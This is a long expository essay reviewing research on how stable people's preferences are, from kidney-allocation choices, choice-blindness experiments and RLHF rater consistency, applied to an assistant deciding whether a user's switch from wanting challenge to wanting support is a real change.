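The 196 people with stable answers concentrated on fewer facts as time went on. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them. If so, a system that learns from their choices should give more weight to the early ones, when they considered everything. Or they may have worked out what mattered and ignored the rest, in which case the later choices should get more weight.

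Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether people grew tired or wiser, because both could lead to the same choices. Similarly, the people who kept using many facts may not have formed a view yet, or they may think that a decision about someone's life deserves full consideration every time. The 153 people in the most changeable group answered faster than the 55 whose models stayed stable, which suggests they deliberated less but doesn't prove it.

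The researchers therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. They asked the 132 people who finished all five sessions to describe their strategy, but only at the end, so the descriptions couldn't show why a strategy had changed during the study. The reasons people give can also be misleading, as the choice-blindness experiments showed.

The doubt about fatigue applies to the September user, who may have learned from six months of objections that they work better with support, or may just be worn down.

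Keswani and colleagues also trained several kinds of AI model to predict the participants' choices. Depending on the method, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the most changeable group than for the most stable one. For the changeable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as the person answered more questions. A user's profile may therefore go out of date fastest for people whose answers were least steady to begin with.

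The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors who allocate real kidneys may answer more consistently. The study also covered only about two weeks, which leaves out most of the preference changes that a personal assistant would encounter.

### Everyday preferences and life events

Li and colleagues followed people for longer to set the rate of preference change in HorizonBench. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each survey, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things such as spicy food, crowds, exercise, planning and risk. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the following survey, they said whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

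Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six linked ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5 percent of 470 events changed preferences. But the result depends heavily on how far a rating has to move before it counts:

| Smallest move that counts | Events that "changed preferences" | Average number of ratings that moved |
|---|---|---|
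| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 |

The same answers could support the claim that most new experiences change people's preferences or the claim that hardly any do, depending on how far a rating must move to count as a change. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, such as going from 2 (disliking something) to 5 (mildly liking it). That threshold is sensible for a benchmark in which a preference flips from one value to another, but the resulting 17.5 percent is not necessarily the rate at which real preferences change. The definition also excludes any event after which all six ratings moved, which matters most at the one-point threshold.

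A bigger problem is that people may give different ratings two weeks apart even if nothing has happened. To tell how much the events contributed, one would need to know how often two to five out of six ratings move as far without an event. Li and colleagues don't report this.

Some invented figures show why it matters. Suppose nobody's preferences ever change, but each rating has a 13 percent chance of landing at least three points from the previous one, independently of the others. The chance that two to five of the six ratings will do this is

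$$\sum_{k=2}^{5}\binom{6}{k}(0.13)^k(0.87)^{6-k}\approx 0.178$$

which is almost exactly the observed rate. A 13 percent chance of so large a slip may seem high, but the published figures don't rule it out. They do contain a hint that the slips weren't all independent. When an event counted as a change, 2.61 ratings had moved on average, whereas independent slips would give about 2.2. Ratings would move together if the events had changed people's preferences, but also if some participants were careless or in a low mood when they filled in a survey.

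Research on how choosing affects liking has had the same problem. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated similarly, then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Choosing may have changed their preferences, but the choice also reveals something about their existing preferences that the first ratings missed, and the second ratings may only reflect that. According to *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Chen and Risen tested this by having some people give both sets of ratings before they chose. Their ratings still appeared to spread apart in line with their later choices, which could not have caused the change.

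Li and colleagues' data could provide a similar comparison. Some participants reported that their planned event had been delayed or cancelled, and the main calculation excludes these cases. If these participants' ratings of the linked preferences changed almost as much as everyone else's, the events probably had little effect. The comparison would be imperfect, because cancelling a holiday can also affect someone. The 52 recurring preferences would give another estimate, but participants chose the six linked preferences because they thought the event might affect them, and those six may be less stable to begin with.

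The participants were also an unusual group. About 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training, all but one were between 18 and 39, and 80 percent were single. People who rate things for a living may use a scale more carefully than most, or may be quicker to click through another survey. Young single people's lives may also change more than those of older people with families. The figures therefore don't show how often a typical assistant user's answers change.

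None of the surveys' 13 preference categories covers how an assistant should talk to someone. HorizonBench includes changes in that kind of preference, such as the restaurant owner's, but they are synthetic.

### How long a constructed preference lasts

If the settings form led the user to build a preference for challenge in March, it matters whether the user still had that preference in April. Psychologists have tested whether such preferences last by measuring people's preferences before a decision, when they make it, and some time later.

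In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to imagine they were looking for work. The students rated features of jobs, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 to +5. They then chose between a job with better pay and more holiday and one with a shorter commute and a private office. Before the choice, their ratings favoured the job they went on to pick by an average of 0.41 points. This rose to 0.95 right after the choice and fell to 0.10 a week later, which was not significantly different from the first figure.

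In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the shift faded much faster in three of the four groups, disappearing within 15 minutes. In the remaining group, students who had chosen the better-paid job still favoured it by 1.19 points, compared with 0.31 before the decision.

Simon and colleagues conclude that people build preferences to get through a decision and then drop them. Their results mostly support this, but the preferences did not fully return to normal. In the first experiment, students also rated how important each feature was on a scale from 0 to 8. Ratings for the features that counted against their chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. The small number of students also makes it hard to be sure that a shift has disappeared completely.

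The students' choices exaggerated their existing preferences rather than reversing them. The students leaned only slightly towards one job, which made it hard to decide, so they came to see that job as clearly better, and the extra enthusiasm then faded. This gives limited support to the argument against a true update, because that argument requires people to rebuild a ranking without keeping the old one. The students did lose the enthusiasm that the decision had added, but many of them had leaned the same way beforehand. Similarly, the March form may have turned a user's mild interest in challenge into a firm request, and that firmness may have faded by the next day.

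The students also had little reason to keep thinking about the jobs, since the experimenters told them that both companies had moved out of state. Simon and colleagues expect constructed preferences to last longer when people keep returning to a decision, as when a driver regrets their choice of car every time they buy petrol. A standing instruction to an assistant is more like the choice of car, because the user is reminded of it whenever the assistant objects to something. Simon and colleagues also expect preferences to last longer when people are learning about something new, and a machine that argues with its user was new to many people.

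### Learning to have a preference

People may develop steadier preferences by making choices. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 39 students choose twelve times from sets of three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power, and then rate all the ovens. In 60 percent of the first half of the choices, the students picked an oven that they later rated below another in the set. In the second half, this fell to 49 percent. Choosing at random would give about 67 percent, so the students started out only a little more consistent than chance. Part of the improvement may be due to timing rather than practice, because the later choices were closer to the final ratings.

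The kind of choice may matter too. In another of their experiments, 84 students listened to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some started with real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. Others started with easy choices, in which one option was the same noise for less money. Everyone then made 45 difficult choices and rated the noises.

Students who had started with easy choices felt surer of their preferences, but Hoeffler and Ariely judged those preferences to be less stable. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups. It comes mainly from how consistency changed during the difficult choices. Students who had started with trade-offs showed no significant trend, as if their preferences had already settled, while the other groups became more consistent.

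A settings page that offers a choice between challenge and support without mentioning the drawbacks of either makes a difficult decision look easy. If these results carry over to such a page, a user could leave it feeling certain about an answer that wouldn't last. But Hoeffler and Ariely tested people within a single session, so they can't show whether practice makes preferences last for months.

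It is also unclear whether people can carry what they learn from one context to another. In *Choice construction versus preference construction*, Amir and Levav (2008) studied people who had made choices that included a decoy, the clearly worse option that produces the attraction effect. Shen and Liu (2016) explain in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* that these people learned to rely on the decoy as a cue and remained uncertain about how much each feature mattered to them.

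Shen and Liu found the opposite. Their students chose among products such as laptops and toothpaste, with or without a decoy. About five minutes later they chose again from sets that included a compromise option, which appeals more to people who are unsure what they want. Students who had seen decoys chose the compromise 31 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who hadn't. Shen and Liu think the decoy taught people about trade-offs by giving them something to compare the other options with. The two studies' results conflict on whether a decoy helps or hinders learning, and Shen and Liu's delay was too short to show much about lasting preferences.

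A decoy's influence may not last. In *Fast then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2019) found that it disappeared when people had time and an incentive to revise their choice.

Other effects of choosing have lasted longer. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports experiments in which people rated odours more favourably after choosing them, both ten minutes and a week later. In one experiment, they chose before smelling anything, so their choices couldn't have reflected existing preferences, but choosing still had a lasting effect on how much they liked the odours. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, however, found no differences in people's ratings of facial attractiveness two weeks after a task in which the experimenters had secretly switched some of their choices. It contrasts this with a study by Sharot and colleagues, who reported effects of choosing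 that lasted more than two years.

These results vary too much to establish how long constructed preferences typically last, but they do show that a preference someone acquired by choosing can last beyond the occasion of the choice.

### Attitudes to risk over many years

Evidence about longer periods comes mostly from surveys of broad attitudes. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of people's appetite for risk from repeated surveys of 579,114 people. Some measures were based on how willing people said they were to take risks, others on how often they said they did risky things, such as drinking or gambling, and the rest on tasks, such as choosing between lotteries.

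Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for questions about willingness, 0.60 for questions about frequency and only 0.25 for tasks, so people's descriptions of themselves were much steadier than their choices in a particular task. Agreement between surveys fell over the years, but some of it lasted, and for the self-descriptions it was only somewhat lower than for major personality traits.

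These figures show whether people who took more risks than others continued to do so, not how often each person repeated an answer, so they can't be compared directly with the kidney results. If everyone became equally more cautious, their ranking by risk-taking would stay the same, and their preferences would look perfectly stable.

Stability also varied widely by subject. Among questions about frequency, reliability was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. The high figure for smoking may not reflect a steady preference, since many smokers would prefer to stop. Measures that combined several questions were considerably more reliable than single questions, which is a reason not to treat one tick on a settings form as a good record of what someone wants.

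The different measures of risk were also only weakly correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, and about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. A person can therefore call themselves a risk taker for years and still choose cautiously when offered a lottery. Differences in reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well measures agreed, so the weak correlations were not mainly due to the unreliable tasks.

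This supports the view that people have lasting dispositions, but it also shows that a broad disposition may reveal little about a particular choice. A user might say for years that they welcome honest criticism, and be broadly right, but that could still be a poor guide to whether they want the assistant to challenge their arguments tonight. Risk is also only a stand-in for values such as honesty or achievement. Li and colleagues asked about several such values, but the results they used to set up the benchmark come from the preferences linked to events and don't show how stable people's values were.

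### Where a preference about an assistant's manner falls

How long a preference lasts probably depends on what it is about. People are likely to be steadiest about familiar tastes, such as the lifelong tea drinker's, because they have tried the options many times and can recall how much they liked them. If one of these answers changes, it is more likely that the person has changed. Tastes can still develop, as with the people Hoeffler and Ariely mention who find their first beer disgusting and later prefer bitter ones. These people change what they like, not just how consistently they report it.

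Broad values and attitudes can last for years, but they often don't determine particular choices. People answer less consistently when a choice involves a hard trade-off, even within two weeks, though their answers are far from random. Some people have a ranking that is too weak to determine their answer every time, and others may be working it out again on each occasion. When the options are also unfamiliar, people's first answers may be little better than guesses about what they will want. A preference they form in order to decide may fade within minutes or last for years.

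A preference about an assistant's manner doesn't fit into just one of these. The concerns behind it are broad and probably lasting, but choosing between them is a hard trade-off. The options were also unfamiliar in March, and by September the user had still tried only one of them as a permanent arrangement.

The user therefore most likely has much the same concerns in both months but no firm preference between challenge and support. If this user departed from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, as someone might on a hard kidney pair, two answers would conflict about a third of the time without any lasting change. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody asked the user the March question again in September, and people may be less likely to volunteer a new standing instruction than to tick a different box. Users with a strong leaning either way would contradict themselves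 much less often, so a reversal from one of them would be better evidence of a genuine change.

There is very little direct evidence. None of these studies asked people how they wanted an assistant to treat them and then asked again months later. A useful study would put the same question to the same users every few weeks for at least half a year. It would need to include people who had used the assistant very little in the meantime, because their answers would show how much change to expect without much new experience of the assistant.

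## Whether observation or questions can tell an update from a rebuilt answer

Some invented numbers show how little an assistant can learn from one contradiction. Suppose that 5 percent of users have updated since they filled in the form. Users who haven't updated contradict their profile 15 percent of the time, a rate within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for people departing from their usual answer. Users who have updated contradict it 85 percent of the time, because they also give an uncharacteristic answer now and then. If a user contradicts their profile once, the chance that they have updated is

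$$\frac{0.05\times 0.85}{0.05\times 0.85+0.95\times 0.15}\approx 0.23$$

An update is now more than four times as likely, but more than three-quarters of the users who send such a message still haven't changed their preference. If the same user contradicts the profile again on an independent occasion, the 0.85 and the 0.15 apply a second time, and the chance of an update rises to about 63 percent. A request that agrees with the profile is equally strong evidence against an update, so if a user asks for support on Monday and for challenge on Thursday, the chance returns to 5 percent.

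The 63 percent figure holds only if the cause of the first contradiction played no part in the second. Within one conversation, it usually does play a part. A user who writes "be supportive" after a painful exchange, and "I mean it, stop arguing" two minutes later, is in the same mood and talking about the same draft. Suppose a user who has just asked for support would repeat the request 80 percent of the time if they hadn't updated, and 90 percent of the time if they had. The second message then raises the chance of an update only from 23 to 25 percent. PersonaMem-v3 lets a repeated pattern count as a real shift, but an assistant that follows this rule should count separate occasions rather than messages.

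The calculation also allows for only two kinds of user, and anyone who accepts the argument against a true update will want to add a third. Suppose that 20 percent of users have no settled ranking and answer as if tossing a coin, while the 75 percent who still have their March ranking contradict it a little under 6 percent of the time. Users who haven't updated then contradict their profiles 15 percent of the time on average, as before, but most of those contradictions now come from users with no settled ranking.

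| Contradictions on separate occasions | Has updated | Still has the March ranking | Has no settled ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None observed yet | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| One | 23% | 23% | 54% |
| Two | 41% | 3% | 56% |
| Three | 55% | Under 1% | 45% |

After two contradictions, the assistant can be nearly certain that the user has no settled preference for challenge, but it can't conclude that they have a settled preference for support. It can only distinguish a user who has updated from one with no ranking over time, because the first will keep asking for support, while the second will eventually ask for challenge again.

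### Watching what people choose

An assistant can learn from a user's choices as well as from their instructions. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), two of a person's choices had as much predictive value as a prompt the person had written about their preferences. Most of the gap between the methods came from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. People also misjudged which method worked better, and often chose the less accurate one. So a user's choices may be a better guide than the instruction "be supportive", even if the user would rather the assistant relied on the instruction.

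But an assistant that always challenges the user, or always supports them, never sees the user choose between the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that offered this choice. Five hundred people had short conversations with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic assistant. They were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

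If the September user took this test and picked the sycophantic assistant, the designers would learn which assistant the user enjoyed talking to, but not which one the user wanted as a reader for their drafts. The result also suggests that many people who tick "challenge my arguments" on a form might choose flattery in a conversation without having changed their preferences, though the experimenters didn't ask them to fill in a form first.

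### Four tests of consistency

The calculation treats the share of users with no settled ranking as known. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a way to find such people among the raters whose judgements train language models. In their notation, a rater's preference about an item can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. A single rating can't reveal a missing preference, because someone without one can still fill in the scale. So they ask again, changing something that shouldn't matter, and compare the answers.

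| What changes | How this could work for the September user | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The time | Show the same form again two weeks later | The person has no opinion |
| The wording | Replace "challenge my arguments" with "point out weaknesses in my reasoning" | The person constructs the answer from the wording |
| The order | List support before challenge | The person anchors on what comes first, or isn't reading carefully |
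| The item | Ask separately about criticism of essays, plans and code | The person has no coherent position, or one that is still forming |

They usually treat two ratings on a 100-point scale as consistent if the ratings differ by no more than 15 points. They then sort responses into four classes. A developer should exclude non-attitudes or give them little weight. For constructed preferences, the developer should ask a better question and interpret the answers cautiously. Measurement artifacts come from faults in the process, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the text. They would use only genuine preferences as they stand, and even these may not be fully formed.

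Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rate replies from language models. The researchers found 683 pairs in which one person had rated very similar material twice, and in 136 of these the scores were at least 15 points apart. Not all 136 are contradictions, because in about half of them the person had sent the same prompt but received a different reply, which may have deserved a different score. The prompt, the reply and the model were all identical in only 44 of the 136.

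They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. One could reasonably call that answer balanced or evasive. The artifacts included a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question.

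Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take the link between content and class as support for their scheme. But they had used the content to decide the class, so the link was partly built in. The greeting also shows how a rating differs from a preference. The rater might have chosen "Hi there! How can I help you today?" over an insult every time without knowing what number a decent greeting deserves. Similarly, the students valued a keyboard above a trackball but let a social security number influence the price.

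The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. In four other pairs, one request was worse than the other, and raters scored the worse one as clearly less harmful in 7.9 percent of cases.

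These percentages depend on one researcher's judgement about which requests were equivalent. On average, people rated the first reactor request 15 points more harmful than the second. The wording may have swayed many of them in the same direction, or they may have seen a difference between the requests that the researcher didn't.

### The flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers use. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, about as many as a developer might employ, and found that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. If that holds elsewhere, what a model learns to refuse could depend on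 who happened to be on the panel.

The measure of inconsistency behind this result doesn't compare two answers to one question, though. For each theme, such as self-harm, it is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

A rater who gives 90 to every request about self-harm scores as highly consistent, while one who gives 95 to the dangerous requests and 10 to the harmless ones scores as inconsistent, even if that rater would give the same ratings next month. The less consistent half may therefore include people who paid closer attention to each request. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 flipped when they contained only the less consistent ones. This is good evidence that the two groups judge harm differently, but it doesn't show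 that either group lacks settled views.

The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent they were. Inconsistency varied by degree, and the inconsistent raters didn't form a separate group. A designer therefore can't tell from a user's age or education how far to trust their answers on a settings form.

### No preference or a weak one

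Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same behaviour. They classify a case by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, which can't show whether a particular rater did.

More data would help, but a researcher would need a lot of it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training a model on it can be defensible. If a researcher asks this person the same question twice, the answers will match 62.5 percent of the time ($0.75^2+0.25^2$), compared with 50 percent for someone with no preference. Over 20 repeated questions, the most that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for a quick check, the answers of the person with the weak preference will match 12.5 times on average. But the answers of someone with no preference will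 match at least 12 times in about a quarter of such tests.

An assistant can't ask a user twenty times how they want it to treat their ideas. Even a second answer isn't independent of the first, because the user may remember it. *The right face at the wrong place* (2023) raises the possibility that a need for consistency leads people to repeat choices they think they made. A user might therefore pass the test by remembering their first answer.

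People can also pass while meaning something the designer didn't intend. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who differ on whether "helpful" means informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding. The September user may likewise always use "supportive" to mean "be polite about it", and be dismayed when the assistant stops pointing out mistakes.

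Someone who has genuinely updated will fail the test over time, since their answers before and after the change will differ. This matters little when the ratings are close together, but it makes the test ambiguous for answers six months apart. If an update is a change in a lasting disposition, it should appear as a steady run of answers in favour of challenge, then a steady run in favour of support, with both holding across changes in wording and mood. The assistant can still collect the second run after September, but its only evidence for the first is one tick on a form from March.

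### Defending a choice one didn't make

An assistant can ask the user what changed, but research on choice blindness gives reason to be careful with the answer. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the outcome of a choice isn't what one chose. If the user replies that the objections were mostly nitpicking, for example, that may look like the cause of a genuine update even when it isn't.

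Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 percent of 354 such trials, and in at most 26 percent when suspicions they mentioned later were counted. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces were less alike.

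Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some were clearly invented. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said she had done so because of the woman's dark hair. But others described the original face. One participant praised the woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. So people sometimes explained their original choice even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

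The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the contents, then asked the shoppers to taste or smell their choice again and say why they preferred it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

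Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to the ratings that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and chose the better one in each pair. In four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants did not object in 91 percent of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen a reply that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. They then praised the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon, as "specific and accurate".

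This figure probably overstates how often people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification said outright that this wasn't the participant's choice, and paid online workers may prefer to finish the task without complaining. Forty percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The justifications also contained more of the original choices than the headline suggests:

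| What the justification described | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply on the page | 21.0% |
| Neither in any detail | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

Among the justifications that clearly fitted one of the two replies, about 62 percent fitted the original choice. An explanation can therefore contain some truth about a choice even when the person giving it doesn't realise that someone has changed the record. But the assistant can't tell from the explanation alone whether it reflects the original choice, and a third of the explanations were too vague to help.

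None of these experiments shows that people had no preference. A shopper may trust the person holding the jar more than their own sense of taste, and a rater comparing two answers about Lucifer has little at stake. Johansson, Hall and Chater, who have done much of this work, accept in *Preference Change through Choice* (2012) that some preferences are impossible to manipulate, and joke that no experiment could make people favour a death sentence. A user who has wanted blunt criticism all their life would probably notice a profile that recorded the opposite preference.

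### When the answer changes the preference

A made-up explanation may also change the person's preferences. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose from the same pairs of faces twice. In the first round only, some of the chosen faces were secretly swapped for the rejected ones. People repeated their original choice 93.3 percent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6 percent of the time after a swap.

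Participants who hadn't noticed the swap chose their original face 43.8 percent of the time, so more often than not they chose the face they had first rejected. Those who had noticed went back to their original choice 82.5 percent of the time. Noticing may not explain the whole gap, since people with stronger preferences may be better at spotting a swap. The comparison that includes every swap avoids this problem and still shows a large shift.

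The shift seems to have come from people's false belief about what they had chosen, not just from looking longer at the rejected face. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues let some people study the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These people stuck to their first choice 78.3 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for those who had been through a swap.

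This design also answers Chen and Risen's objection that a choice may only reveal an existing preference, because the experimenters decided which face a person seemed to have chosen. Other researchers have had people choose blindly. In one experiment that Johansson and colleagues describe, people picked between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, but people later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had picked. The effects in blind-choice studies average about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with nearly three-quarters for the final ratings after the face swaps.

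Being asked for reasons may make the change last. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports that people given false feedback about their political answers still showed the effect about a week later, and that it was strongest in those who could explain the false answers freely. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) also found lasting changes in two experiments, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. The evidence on duration is mixed, because the study of faces mentioned earlier found no difference after two weeks. But Strandberg and colleagues plausibly suggest that political views can be stable in everyday life and become flexible once people start arguing for them.

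An assistant with a faulty memory could produce the same effect by accident. Suppose it has recorded the March answer wrongly and asks the user, "You told me in March that you like encouragement. What is it about encouragement that helps you?" A user with no strong view might accept the premise, think of a reason and come away liking encouragement more. The user's own words would then seem to confirm the assistant's mistake. Nobody has run this experiment with an assistant, but its main elements are the same as those of the experiments with photographs.

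### Changing the question

The assistant can influence the answer without saying anything false. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game. A delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They taught all participants these rules, then showed them pairs of short routes to compare.

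Developers who train a system on such comparisons have to assume something about how people make them. On one common assumption, people prefer the route that earns more points along the way. On another, they prefer the route whose moves fall least short of the best available. A route that collects a coin while heading away from the destination can win on the first standard and lose on the second. In symbols, the two quantities are

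$$\sum_t r_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the number of points earned at step $t$, $V^*(s_t)$ is the most the vehicle can expect to earn from its position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the most it can expect if it first makes the move $a_t$. People prefer a high total on the first measure and a low one on the second.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to make people's answers fit whichever assumption the developer had made, including changing only the question. They asked some participants "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers toward that standard. The question about decision-making moved them slightly toward its own standard, but the shift could have been chance. In a version of the game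 with an element of luck, neither reworded question significantly moved answers in the intended direction, and one significantly moved them toward a standard it wasn't meant to favour.

Only nine or ten people answered each question, and the effects were small, so these results are better evidence that wording can matter than of how much it matters. Training people to apply a standard worked better. The reworded questions also weren't equivalent, so participants who gave different answers didn't violate procedure invariance. They may have been answering different questions.

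That is still a problem for anyone who stores the answers as "what the person prefers". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the question changes only how people express their values. This is reasonable in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring rules. The September user has no scoring rules for challenge and support, so there may be no fixed set of values that the assistant could use to decide which question was the right one.

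### What the answers are still good for

If people often compose their reasons afterwards, a user who says "your objections were mostly nitpicking" may be wrong about why they wrote the September message, and the bruising exchange may have had more to do with it. But an explanation can be wrong about the past and still predict what the person will do next. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the belief went along with a change in behaviour, which the researchers followed for up to four months. Knowing what these people believed about their childhood would therefore have helped predict what they ate, even though the belief was false.

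The assistant can treat the user's reason the same way, as a prediction to check. Someone who objects only to nitpicking should welcome a warning about a serious flaw. If they do, the reason is a useful guide to how they want the assistant to behave, whatever caused the September message. If they resent the warning, the reason was incomplete. This test doesn't require knowing the user's motives, but it can't show whether the user already had the reason in September or adopted it when they stated it.

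If the user had no settled ranking, a confirming question that leads them to form one doesn't overwrite anything. It may even help them, since they and the assistant can now both rely on the resulting rule. People settle many things this way. For instance, a diner may have no preference between still and sparkling water until the waiter asks. The assistant can act on such an answer even if the user didn't hold that preference before the question.

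This defence fails if the user already had a ranking and the question displaced it, or if the assistant steered them toward the answer that suited its developer, which the standards for acceptable influence would rule out. It also depends on what is at stake. A preference that the assistant's own question produced is enough to set the tone of tomorrow's replies, but a company shouldn't cite it as independent evidence that people like its assistant to flatter them.

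The experiments suggest some precautions. The assistant should show the user what they ticked in March and wrote in September, with the dates, so that they can spot an error in the record before defending it. It should let the user choose before it asks for reasons, because explaining a preference recorded by mistake may lead them to adopt it. If the user chooses support, the assistant can record a clear instruction for the future. It should leave the cause of the September message marked as unknown unless the user's later choices provide better evidence than their explanation.
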